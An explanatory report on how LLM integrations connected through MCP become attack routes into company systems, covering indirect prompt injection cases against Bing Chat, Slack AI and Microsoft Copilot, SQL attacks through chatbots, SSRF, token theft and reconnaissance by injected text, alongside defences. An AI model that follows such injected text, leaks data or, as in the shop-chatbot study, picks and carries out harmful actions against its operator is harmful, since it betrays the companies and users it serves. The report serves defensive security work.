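# LLM integrations as a way into company systems: how attackers map connected tools, move onward, and what this means for access control

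## What an LLM integration is and how it can become a way in

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a calendar or look up an order. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model instead suggests a list of steps, which the user carries out one by one. To overcome this limit, companies connect the model to their own systems. An LLM integration is a language model together with the tools, data and credentials that an organisation has connected to it. A tool is a function, such as searching mail or querying a database, that software can run when the model outputs a request for it. A connector is the software and stored credential that link the model to one outside system.

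An integration that can search mail and query a database for an employee can do the same for an attacker who gains influence over it. Researchers were describing this danger by February 2023, and much of the security work since then has focused on whose permissions software should use when it acts on text from several people at once.

Early integrations needed separate code for each pairing of application and system. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call tools offered by servers, known as tool servers. In July 2026 the project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. The application a person uses, such as a chat window or coding editor, is called the host, and it opens one client for each tool server. Under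 Model Context Protocol's outline of the architecture, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. But the host holds the full conversation, so the model still reads text from every server together.

### An invented company

Pellworth, an invented company, sells and repairs heat pumps. Its support staff use an assistant with four connectors.

| System | What it holds | Who can put text into it | Credential the connector uses |
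|---|---|---|---|
| Public tickets | Questions and attachments from customers | Anyone who fills in the web form | Service account that can read every ticket and post replies |
| Customer records | Addresses, contracts, staff notes | Staff | Service account that can read every record |
| SQL database | Orders, invoices, and a settings table with the courier firm's access key | Pellworth's own software | One shared login that can read every table |
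| Mail | The mailbox of the employee using the assistant | Anyone who knows the address | Token that can search, send and delete as that employee |

The assistant has a tool for searching mail but none for sending it, although the search tool's token permits both. All four tool servers run on one machine inside Pellworth's network, and a configuration file on that machine contains their credentials. These are ordinary choices, and each saved someone a few hours of work.

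### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks the assistant whether the customer in a certain ticket has paid for a replacement pump.

1. The client asks each tool server what it offers and receives a name, a description and a set of parameters for every tool. It then puts the names and descriptions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the employee's question, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, set out.
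2. The model writes a proposed call, consisting of the name of the ticket tool and the ticket number. Nothing has yet happened outside the model.
3. The client reads the proposal, shows it to the employee if the designers built in a confirmation step, and sends the call to the tool server.
4. The tool server takes its stored credential for the ticket system and makes the request.
5. The ticket system checks the credential and returns the ticket.
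6. The tool server passes the result back as text. The client adds it to the context, the running text that the model reads before it writes anything further. The model now proposes a database query for the invoice, and the loop resumes at step 2.

The model performs no permission check in this loop. It may decline to propose a call, but the refusal is only output, and no system enforces it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, assigns responsibility for access control and oversight to the software around the model. Servers must "implement proper access controls", and there should be a "human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a designer can let calls run unattended and still conform.

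At Pellworth, the check that limits access comes at step 5, when the database verifies the credential. The database cannot distinguish a query that began with the employee from one that began with a sentence a customer typed into a ticket, because both arrive through the same login. The tool server could add a check at step 4, for instance by refusing queries about any customer other than the one in the ticket. Someone has to write that check, and the standard cannot supply it, because only Pellworth knows what a support employee should see.

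### Tokens, scopes and whose permission they carry

Connectors to online services commonly hold OAuth tokens, credentials that let one application act in another without the user's password. Before OAuth, an application needed the user's password to access their data. It could then do everything the user could, and the user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other application that used it.

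*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), an October draft of the standard's next version, describes the replacement, in which the application sends the person to an authorization server to log in and approve the request. The server then issues the application an access token with a limited lifetime and a scope, which lists the actions and data the token permits. The service holding the data enforces that scope, so an application with a read-only token cannot change a record.

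The authorization server evaluates policy once, when it creates the token. After that, as Hardt and colleagues explain, the service holding the data only has to validate the token. This makes OAuth practical across many services, but it also means the service checks each tool call against an approval someone gave earlier, perhaps last month. The token contains no information about why the request is being made now.

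An application with delegated access acts for a person who has approved it. An application can also act on its own behalf under an arrangement made in advance, usually through a service account. Pellworth's mail connector has delegated access, so an employee can search only their own mailbox. The database connector has a service account, so a trainee and the head of finance can get the same invoices through the assistant. Delegated access is narrower, but it does not distinguish what the employee wants from a stranger's text that enters the same session, because both lead to calls under the employee's name.

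Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, which anyone who holds a copy can use. Hardt and colleagues recommend binding a token to its sender, so that a thief would need a cryptographic key as well. Many applications also hold a refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there let users name a file for debugging output. The operators also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission,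 and the billing information was lost.

Hardy blames the problem on the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user and the operators, with no way to specify which it meant to use for a given file. The term "confused deputy" has since been used for a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority. Blocking the billing file by name is not enough, because other sensitive files exist and more will come. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user who wants output written to a file then has to give the compiler a capability for that file, and someone without access to the billing file does not have one for it.

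The assistant at Pellworth is in the same position as the compiler. It has authority from the employee and from three service accounts, and it acts on text that customers wrote. The compiler received the file name in a separate field, where a programmer could attach a rule to it, but a language model receives everything as one stretch of text.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the application. In the indirect form, it arrives in content that the user did not write. The indirect form matters most for company systems because the attacker needs no account there. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named it in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4. An attacker could plant text on a web page and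 wait for a search to retrieve it, or send it directly to an assistant that processes mail. The text also worked when it was invisible to human readers. Greshake and colleagues also warned that models built into company infrastructure could serve as backdoors, though in February 2023 this was mostly a forecast.

The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such remedy and may never have one. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because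 it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, and nothing inside it marks one part as instruction and another as data. Training a model to favour its developer's instructions, or labelling untrusted text, makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not create a boundary between instructions and data.

Measurements from 2025 fit that view. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 attack instances with 405 tools over MCP, placing hostile text in tool names, descriptions, parameters and results. The highest success rate was about 76%. More capable models were more vulnerable, apparently because they were better at calling tools and following instructions. In most of these attacks, the attacker operated a tool server that the victim had already connected, so the figure doesn't estimate the risk to a company that chooses its servers carefully. The models tested are also old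 now. The practical advice does not depend on the exact rate. David C tells designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the tools, and to put the limits in ordinary software outside the model.

### Three ways an integration becomes a pivot

A pivot is a compromised component that an attacker uses to reach others. An LLM integration can become a pivot through injected text, a stolen token, or the server that runs it, and each of these routes requires a different defence.

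**An attacker can use the model's authority by injecting text.** A stranger files a ticket with Pellworth that contains instructions about other customers' invoices. An employee asks for a summary, the model proposes a database query, and the shared login permits it. If the model then puts the result into a reply to the ticket, the stranger has the data. Every credential check succeeds, but the assumption about where the call's parameters came from is wrong. A draft on MCP security, filed by an individual contributor with the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, describes the same gap: tool servers trust parameters to come from a host that has vetted its inputs, but often the host has not. The draft proposes that servers treat every parameter as untrusted. The attack works only if the model follows the injected instructions, and the attacker can reach only the tools that the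 assistant offers.

**A stolen token works without the model.** *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, covers attackers who present stolen application tokens in place of login credentials. An attacker with Pellworth's mail token can connect to the mail service directly, bypassing the assistant's prompt filters and confirmation dialogs. The assistant's tools could only search mail, but the token also lets the attacker send and delete it. The token's scope and lifetime still apply. However, a refresh token weakens the time limit because an attacker can use it to obtain new access tokens without prompting the user, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes in *Steal Application Access Token*.

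An attacker may be able to get a token without breaking into the place where a company stores them. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy attack that doesn't involve the model. Some MCP proxies connect many AI applications to one outside service and present a single fixed identity to it. Once a user has approved that identity, the service leaves a cookie in the user's browser as a record of consent. An attacker registers a new application with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the proxy's authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. The attack works because nothing checks that the user has consented to each application separately.

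**An attacker can take over the server or make it send requests on their behalf.** An attacker who takes over the machine that runs Pellworth's tool servers gets all the credentials in its configuration file. MITRE D3FEND's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* notes that companies often leave keys, tokens and database connection strings in poorly protected places for convenience, even though dedicated secret stores exist. The attacker also gains control of a machine inside the network and can use any connection the firewall allows it.

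An attacker can sometimes reach internal systems without a full takeover. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker gets a server to send a request to a destination the attacker chooses. The security firm Bishop Fox describes the usual pattern with tool servers, in which a tool accepts a web address as a parameter and the server fetches the content there and returns it in the result. Because the request comes from inside the network, it passes a firewall that would have stopped the attacker. Model Context Protocol's guidance covers a related route, in which a hostile tool server supplies addresses that the client fetches while setting up authorization. In both cases, the software fails to check the destination. Exposed targets can include administration pages that only internal machines can open and the metadata service from which a cloud machine gets its credentials. Error messages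 also reveal which internal systems exist. Bishop Fox also cites a case in mcp-atlassian, a tool server for Atlassian's workplace software, where request forgery was one step in an attack that ended with the attacker's code running on the server.

Attackers can easily combine these routes. For example, injected text can lead a model to call a tool that fetches an internal address. If the response contains a credential, the attacker no longer needs the model.

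### Finding out before entry and after it

Reconnaissance means finding out what systems, tools, data and permissions are within reach. MITRE ATT&CK treats it as gathering information to plan future operations, including the break-in itself. Scanning the internet for exposed tool servers is one example. For attacks that use injected text, *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) places reconnaissance after entry, when the injected text has the model report which files, tools and data stores are available. An attacker can therefore plant text on a web page without knowing which assistant will read it, and let the next step depend on what the model finds. The paper adds that many attacks skip this stage because the attacker wrote the text for one known product.

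A list of tools is valuable to an attacker because it shows what there is to take and how to get it out. MITRE D3FEND's *Tool Definitions* gives document stores as an example of the data within reach and sending mail as an example of a way to get it out. The timing also determines where a defender has to look. Scans from outside appear in network logs, whereas questions that injected text puts to a model appear, if anywhere, in the records of prompts and tool calls. This is one reason David C advises logging both and paying attention to failed calls, since an attacker usually needs several attempts.

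### A leak or a further system

If injected text makes the assistant copy one customer's invoice into another customer's ticket, the leak is within granted access, because Pellworth had already given the assistant permission to read invoices. Lateral movement, by contrast, means going from one compromised system or account to another. MITRE ATT&CK describes attackers pivoting through several systems and accounts as they explore a network, sometimes with legitimate credentials, which are harder to notice than tools they bring themselves.

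A data leak can lead to lateral movement if the leaked data includes a credential. Document stores, code repositories and mailboxes often contain passwords and keys, and MITRE D3FEND lists searching them through an assistant's tools as a separate technique, *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*. Brodt and colleagues use "lateral movement" more broadly, to include cases in which injected text makes one agent trigger another inside the same application, or copies itself into outgoing mail that other people's assistants will read. Their counts of lateral movement therefore include attacks in which nobody stole a credential.

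Pellworth's settings table shows the difference between a leak and a way into another system. If injected text leads the assistant to read the table and post the courier firm's access key in a ticket, that is a serious leak. Once the attacker uses the key to log in to the courier's system and redirect deliveries, they have moved into a system that Pellworth never connected to the assistant. A review of the assistant's permissions would list the settings table but not the courier's system.

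## 2023 and 2024: injected text reaches plugins, databases and company data

In September 2022, prompt injection looked like a way to make chatbots say silly things. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the problem and called SQL injection the "obvious parallel", because in both cases a program joins a stranger's text onto its own instructions. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) repeated the comparison for a wider readership a few days later.

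The comparison with SQL injection was reassuring because programmers know how to stop it. Willison hoped that model providers would offer something like a parameterised query, with one slot for instructions and another for data. Others suggested filters, using rules that match suspicious patterns or a second model that flags attacks.

Four days later, Willison himself raised doubts in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), arguing that a filter that works 99% of the time only delays a persistent attacker, and that the defences would have to be tested again from scratch with each new model version. By April 2023 he considered separate slots "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on existing models, and Britain's cyber agency later rejected the SQL comparison on similar grounds. These objections were mostly about how often injection would succeed. The remote-work bot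 could do little more than embarrass its owner, so nobody had much reason yet to ask what damage a successful injection could do.

### Web pages that steer the assistant beside them

In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described test applications in which a model could search the web, read and send mail, look up contacts and keep notes. Every tool returned prepared content, so the tests touched no real system. In one test, the model fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server each time the user asked for something. In another, the model saved the injected text in its notes. The researchers then reset the model, and the text took effect again when the user asked about the previous conversation.

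Kai Greshake told Vice that the team got access to Bing Chat only after releasing the first version of the paper. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and, if the user allowed it, let the model read the open page. The researchers hid instructions in a part of a page that the browser does not display. One set of instructions gave only the goal of learning the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. Bing Chat then asked about the journalist's plans, work and pen name, and offered a link with the name encoded in its address. The attacker gained no access to any account. The attack relied on the user's trust in Bing Chat, and the name would be sent only if the user clicked the link.

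Bing Chat had a filter that ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, which is text meant to override a model's safety rules. The same text worked when it came from a web page, apparently because the filter checked the conversation but not the material the model retrieved.

These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rates for them, though the researchers say their injected text often worked on the first attempt. Results were weaker for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, because the injected text lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The team had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the paper's warnings about those products were predictions. Greshake noted on the demonstration's page, which was hosted on GitHub Pages, that Microsoft had responded by stopping Bing Chat from reading pages on that service. That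 block would not stop an attacker who used another host.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found a way to get data out of Bing Chat without the user clicking anything, which he describes in *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The chat window turned certain text in the model's answer into images. To load an image, a browser automatically sends the image's full address to the server that hosts it. Rehberger's injected text made the model add a summary of the page and the conversation to such an address, along with any passwords on the page. An attacker could place the text in a reader's comment or an advertisement on a page they didn't own.

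Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it was fixed. His attack no longer worked, and he found that the browser would now load images only from a few Microsoft addresses. A restriction like this stops attackers from using image requests to send data to their own servers, but the model can still follow injected text.

ChatGPT had the same leak. Roman Samoilenko described it in April 2023, and OpenAI started to mitigate it only in December, according to Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. Plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services, gave attackers more ways to reach user data. *ChatGPT Plugins* shows that anyone who controlled the data a plugin retrieved could steal the chat history. Plugins also often ran without the user's confirmation, so injected text could trigger them. OpenAI's store rules later forbade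 this, but Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* found the enforcement inconsistent.

By June 2024, the image leak had appeared in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Writer.com and GitHub (Willison, 2024, *GitHub Copilot Chat*). GitHub fixed it by blocking images from untrusted domains. Each company had combined private data, untrusted text and a display that loads images, and each had to discover the leak separately.

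### From a user's words to a database query

In the post that named prompt injection, Willison mentioned that he had been using GPT-3 to turn ordinary questions into SQL queries. A year later, public websites could offer this through a chatbot. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested what a hostile visitor could do with such a chatbot.

Researchers built a small job site using LangChain, a library that connects models to other software. When a visitor asks a question, LangChain sends the model the question and a description of the database's tables. The model writes an SQL query, LangChain runs it, and the model turns the result into an answer. A parameterised query cannot help, because the visitor's words shape the entire query and not just one value in it. The database runs the query because it comes from a trusted login.

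The researchers let that login run any statement on any database table. They call this naive, but they wanted to test the model as the only safeguard. They ran each of seven attacks 30 times on GPT-3.5, using a chatbot limited to one query per question and, where possible, another that could make several. The last column of the table shows which defences stopped each attack when the researchers repeated it on an online bookshop.

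| Attack | Success with a single query | Success with several queries | Defence that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | 100% | 100% | Database permissions |
| Change a record | 100% | 100% | Database permissions |
| Read out a table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, or preloaded data |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Database permissions |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, or preloaded data |
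| Plant text that falsifies another user's answer | 100% | 60% | Second model |
| Plant text that changes the email address on an account | Not possible | 100% | Database permissions, or second model |

In the first three attacks, the visitor only had to ask. The researchers then added a rule to the prompt that the model should write only queries that read data. This stopped a crude attempt but failed against a message formatted to look as if the model had already carried out the same request. Another rule limited answers to the visitor's own data, but a message claiming to come from a different visitor got around it. The application had a record of who was logged in, but it passed this to the model as another sentence in the prompt, which the visitor could contradict.

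In the last two attacks, the attacker submitted a job advertisement with instructions in its description through the site's normal form, without ever using the victim's chatbot. When another visitor later asked about jobs, the database query returned the advertisement and the model read the instructions. In the version with several queries, the model then changed the email address on someone's account to the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over the account. It then answered the visitor's question and left out the advertisement. Strangers could submit instructions through Pellworth's ticket form in the same way.

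Pedro and colleagues tried the attacks on six other models. Two were too unreliable to run the chatbot that could make several queries. GPT-4 resisted best. The researchers could not reproduce the email attack on it, and the other attacks needed more elaborate text. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2 the email attack changed the address, but the model either mentioned the change in its answer or repeated the update endlessly. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, since neither had recognised an attack.

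These models are obsolete, so the percentages are now only of historical interest, but the path from question to database does not depend on those models. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) still explains the attack using a chatbot whose database account can run any statement on any table.

**Database permissions** were the most dependable of the four defences. The site opens two connections to the database, one for its ordinary functions and a read-only one for the chatbot. The database rejects any query from the chatbot that would change data, whatever the model has written, and the check takes almost no time. This stopped all the attacks that altered the database, but the chatbot could still read other people's records because the researchers' permissions applied to whole tables. At Pellworth, a read-only login without access to the settings table would keep the courier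 firm's key away from the assistant. The assistant could still pull up any customer's invoice if a trainee asked for it or a ticket contained instructions to do so.

**Query rewriting** addresses that gap. Software between the model and the database replaces each sensitive table in the query with a version that contains only the current user's rows, so a query for every email address on the site returns only that user's address. The rewriting added about two milliseconds per query. It works because the application takes the user's identity from the login session and never from the conversation. Pellworth's staff need to see many customers' records, so the company would have to adapt the method, perhaps by limiting each session to the customer in the open ticket.

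The other two defences have narrower uses. The site can load a user's own data into the prompt in advance so the chatbot doesn't need to query for it, but this is practical only for small amounts of data. It can also have a second model check query results for injected text before the first model reads them. Each check took about 0.4 seconds, and Pedro and colleagues consider this only a partial defence because an attacker can try to fool the second model too. Together, the four defences stopped all seven attacks. However, the researchers reran their original attacks and did not write new ones to beat the defences, so the test provides the least evidence about how well the second model would work against a real attacker.

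### Mail and messages inside companies

Injected text can spread through a mail assistant that can both read and send messages. In one of Greshake and colleagues' test applications, the model read an incoming message, looked up the user's contacts and sent them the injected text, where other assistants might read it. Morris II, a research worm from March 2024, developed this idea with text that makes a mail assistant copy it into outgoing messages. Both were laboratory demonstrations. Such a worm needs an assistant that sends mail without a person's approval. Pellworth's assistant has no tool for sending mail, so it could not spread the worm that way.

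**Slack AI** answers questions from a company's Slack messages. It searches the user's private channels and all public channels in the workspace, including those the user never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, describes an attacker with an ordinary account in the workspace. The attacker opens a public channel, remains its only member and posts instructions there. A developer has saved an access key in a private channel.

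When the developer asks Slack AI for the key, the search finds both messages and the model reads them together. The model answers that an error has occurred and offers a link to log in again. The link's URL contains the key, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker, who has no access to the private channel and doesn't need to know what is in it. The answer cites only the developer's own message, so the developer can't tell from it where the instructions came from.

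Slack's permission checks all worked correctly, since the developer was entitled to read both messages. Slack at first judged PromptArmor's evidence insufficient and replied that it was "intended behavior" for all members to see public messages. That was true, but the same behavior let any member write text that everyone else's assistant might read.

Slack (2024) says it deployed a patch on 20 August, the day the post appeared, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain what it had changed. Slack also stressed that the attacker needed an account in the same workspace. PromptArmor thought this protection was weakening, because Slack AI had started reading uploaded files on 14 August and an employee might upload a document that an outsider had prepared. PromptArmor had finished testing before then and did not try this attack.

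**Microsoft 365 Copilot** answers questions from an employee's mail and documents. An attacker doesn't need an account to reach it, because anyone can email the employee. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack that Rehberger reported in early 2024 and made public that August. When Copilot processed his email, the text in it led Copilot to search the mailbox for other messages without the employee's confirmation. Copilot then produced a link whose address held the contents of those messages in invisible characters, and clicking the link sent the data out.

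The theft from Bing Chat had been limited to the open page and the conversation. With Copilot, an attacker could use injected text to direct the assistant to fetch anything the employee was allowed to read. Rehberger retrieved sales figures and the codes Slack sends to confirm a login. Such codes can help an attacker get into another system, though Rehberger did not use them that way.

Microsoft had closed Rehberger's first report, which covered only the hidden characters, as low severity within a day. He sent a demonstration of the complete attack in February, and by July the attack no longer worked. Copilot seemed to have stopped showing links. Rehberger had also recommended that Copilot not call tools automatically, but Microsoft did not answer when he asked what it had changed. He noted that prompt injection itself was still possible.

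The security company Zenity showed further attacks on Copilot at the Black Hat conference the same month. TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) reports that the employee did not have to open the email, because Copilot retrieved mail by default when it answered questions. Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) includes a demonstration in which Copilot gave false bank details while still citing the genuine file. Blocking links and images would not help against this attack, because the loss occurs when an employee pays the wrong account and no data has to leave the company. Zenity also released a tool that used Copilot to list a user's closest colleagues and documents, an early case of reconnaissance by prompt. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, said the company was working with Microsoft on everything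 it had presented.

### A request from inside Microsoft's network

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft service for building custom assistants. A customer can set a phrase that makes the assistant send a web request from Microsoft's servers. *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how the security company Tenable used this feature for server-side request forgery. Tenable's researchers typed an address into a form as ordinary customers, without using injected text.

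Microsoft had blocked requests to internal addresses, but Copilot Studio checked only the address that the customer entered. Tenable entered the address of its own server, which redirected the request to an internal address. The cloud metadata service also rejected requests with a header marking them as forwarded. Copilot Studio let customers put line breaks into headers, and Tenable used these to move that header into a part of the request that the metadata service ignored.

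Tenable could then go from one system to the next.

1. The metadata service returned an access token for the identity under which the assistant's machine ran.
2. With that token, the management interface of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, listed an internal database and gave out its master keys.
3. A firewall admitted only Microsoft's own machines to the database. The assistant's requests came from one of them, so Tenable could read and write there.

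This is lateral movement in the strict sense, because Tenable used credentials it had found to enter systems it had no permission to use. The exposed asset was the service's position inside Microsoft's network. Tenable had not reached any user's mail or documents and saw no other customer's information immediately within reach. But many customers shared the infrastructure, and Tenable could not tell how much harm someone with write access might do. A company would not have found this problem by reviewing which of its own files an assistant could open.

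Tenable reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 June 2024. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024) states that Microsoft fixed all affected services and that customers did not need to act. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure* reports that Microsoft called the flaw fully mitigated in its advisory of 6 August. The flaw is usually tracked as CVE-2024-38206, although Tenable's advisory lists CVE-2024-7790.

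### Why attention moved to the connections

*Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Bargury's (2024) slides for Black Hat, divides an attack on an assistant into three requirements: a way in, control over the model's instructions, and a way to get data out or cause some other effect. The filters proposed in 2022 were meant to deny attackers control over the instructions. The repairs that vendors disclosed, or that researchers could observe, mostly removed a way out. Those repairs worked against the reported attacks, but each covered one route in one product. In 2026 the security company Varonis found three more serious flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products, and the attacks on all three began with a single link. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that the latest flaw is closed but that indirect prompt injection remains an open problem across the industry.

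Rehberger (2023) had already told a conference audience that prompt injection had no deterministic solution and might never have one. His slides advise developers to distrust the model's output and give the model as few privileges as possible. In a later survey of 36 studies and incidents, Brodt and colleagues explain why comparing prompt injection to SQL injection understated the problem. SQL injection usually damages only one database, whereas injected text can use any permission or tool the application has. The remote-work bot could only post on Twitter, but Bargury said that once he controlled an employee's Copilot, he could do whatever it could do on the employee's behalf.

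## 2024 and 2025: how attackers find out what an assistant can reach

Rehberger and Bargury could study Copilot before they attacked it, since anyone can read Microsoft's documentation or buy a licence and practise. A stranger who submits a ticket to Pellworth has no documentation or practice copy, and doesn't know that the assistant can query a database, that one of its tables contains a courier firm's key, or even that a language model will read the ticket.

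Attackers can learn what an assistant can reach from four sources: the model's own answers, the list of tools that a tool server gives its clients, configuration files, and the assistant's behaviour, such as its error messages and outgoing connections. An attacker who can only plant text for the assistant to read has to work through the model. Reading the tool list directly requires a connection to the tool server, and reading a configuration file requires access to the machine it is on or to a copy of the file.

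| Source | What an attacker can learn | Control | What the control leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | The assistant's job, its tools, the data it can read, any secret in its prompt | Give the model only the tools and descriptions its task needs, and keep secrets out of the prompt | Whatever the task needs |
| Tool server's list | Each tool's name, purpose and parameters, which point to data sources and ways out | Require a login, and list only the tools that the caller may use | That caller's own tools |
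| Configuration files | Tools, data sources, standing instructions and often working credentials | Restrict who can read the files, and move credentials to a secret store | Names of tools and systems, to anyone who can still read the file |
| Behaviour | Which tools exist, what input they accept, which internal systems respond, whether data can leave | Return plain errors, and allow connections only to approved destinations | Whether a request succeeded |

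Companies often try a simpler way to control the model's answers, which is to instruct it not to reveal certain information. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends guidelines that include instructions not to reveal system prompts or credentials. According to the catalogue, guidelines work best alongside software that checks the model's inputs and outputs. An instruction removes nothing from the model's context, so an attacker can still use injected text to exploit whatever is there.

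### Injected text that questions the model first

In most of the 2023 demonstrations, the attacker decided in advance what the injected text should make the model do. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, tested whether an attacker could leave that decision to the model. They wanted to answer the objection that outsiders can't see an application's prompts and so can't write an attack that fits it. They call input that turns a model against the application it serves "promptware".

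The researchers built a test application, a chatbot for an online shop. It had one tool that wrote SQL queries, another that ran them and a third that formatted the answer. Its prompts described two database tables, one listing products with their prices and shipping costs, and the other listing customers with their balances, addresses and phone numbers. The attacker was a customer typing into the chat window, with no other access and no knowledge of how the chatbot worked.

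The attacker's message got to the database tool in four steps.

1. The chatbot added the message to a planning prompt. The model returned the usual plan of writing a query, running it and formatting the answer.
2. To write the query, the chatbot called the model again with the attacker's whole message and the description of the tables.
3. The model followed the message instead of answering a shopper's question. It worked through a series of general questions and finished with a query of its own.
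4. The plan called for the chatbot to send that output to the tool that runs queries.

The general questions did not mention shops, prices or databases. Cohen and colleagues divide the attack into six stages. The message first overrides the model's safety rules. It then has the model work out what application it is part of and what valuable data it can reach. In the last three stages, the model lists harmful actions, picks one and carries it out. The model's answers stay in the text it is writing, so it can base later answers on earlier ones.

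The model correctly described itself as a shopping assistant. It listed five possible actions, chose to change prices and wrote a query that cut every price in the shop by 10%.

It is unknown whether a real database would have accepted that query. Cohen and colleagues call this a separate issue, since they set out only to show that a model could choose and prepare an attack in an unfamiliar environment. A read-only login, the most dependable defence in Pedro and colleagues' tests, would have blocked the query. Brodt and colleagues later recorded the outcome as a modified SQL table, which the experiment did not show.

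The model's account of the data was also partly wrong. It correctly listed customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, which were in the second table, but it also listed credit card numbers, bank details, browsing histories, private messages and medical records, none of which appeared in the prompts. These were apparently guesses at what a shop might store. The mistake didn't affect this attack, because the price column was real. An attacker who went after the medical records would have got only failed queries, which a defender can spot in the logs. The same mistake could mislead a company that asks its assistant what it can reach, so the tool list and the credentials are better evidence.

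Brodt and colleagues call this study the first to show reconnaissance by injected text, and it is the only one of their 36 cases that they mark as including reconnaissance. Nassi is an author of both papers. Zenity's Copilot tool from the same month also gathered information through prompts, but a person chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

### What a tool server tells its clients

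A tool server normally lists exactly what it offers, whereas a model can make up tools and data. In the versions of MCP that companies used in 2024 and 2025, a client got the server's list as follows.

1. The client sent an opening message with the protocol version it supported, the features it could handle and details of its own software. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) required this to be the first exchange.
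2. The server replied with its own version, identity and capabilities. The capabilities indicated whether the server offered any tools, without naming them.
3. The client confirmed that it was ready, which completed the handshake.
4. The client asked for the tools. Along with each tool's name and description, the server returned a schema, which is a machine-readable account of the parameters that the tool accepts, including their types and which of them are compulsory.

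The July 2026 version removed the handshake. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so a client can ask for the tool list in its first message. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) describes a new discovery call that servers must also support. It returns the server's supported versions, capabilities and identity in one reply, sometimes with plain-language advice to the model on how to use the server. Clients don't have to make this call. Servers running older versions still expect a handshake.

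The change saves an intruder a message or two but removes no real protection, because the handshake was meant to establish compatibility. A server had to check credentials separately to determine whether a client was entitled to the list, and it still must.

The tool list describes what each tool is for and what input it takes. The model needs these details to propose a working call, and they are also useful to an intruder. One example in the Model Context Protocol specification is a tool that runs SQL on Google Cloud Spanner, with one parameter for the region and another for the query. An intruder who reads that entry learns that the company uses Spanner and that the tool takes free-form SQL. A vaguer description would hide the product but could make the model worse at choosing the right tool. Clients can also subscribe to notices that the list has changed, so an intruder who stays connected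 can find out when the company adds a tool.

The specification allows a server to vary its tool list according to the authorization that comes with each request. For example, the server can validate the access token, read its scopes and return only the tools they permit. A Pellworth trainee could then see the ticket tool but not the invoice tool. For this to work, the assistant would have to send each employee's own token to the tool servers, because a shared credential would give the trainee and the head of finance the same list.

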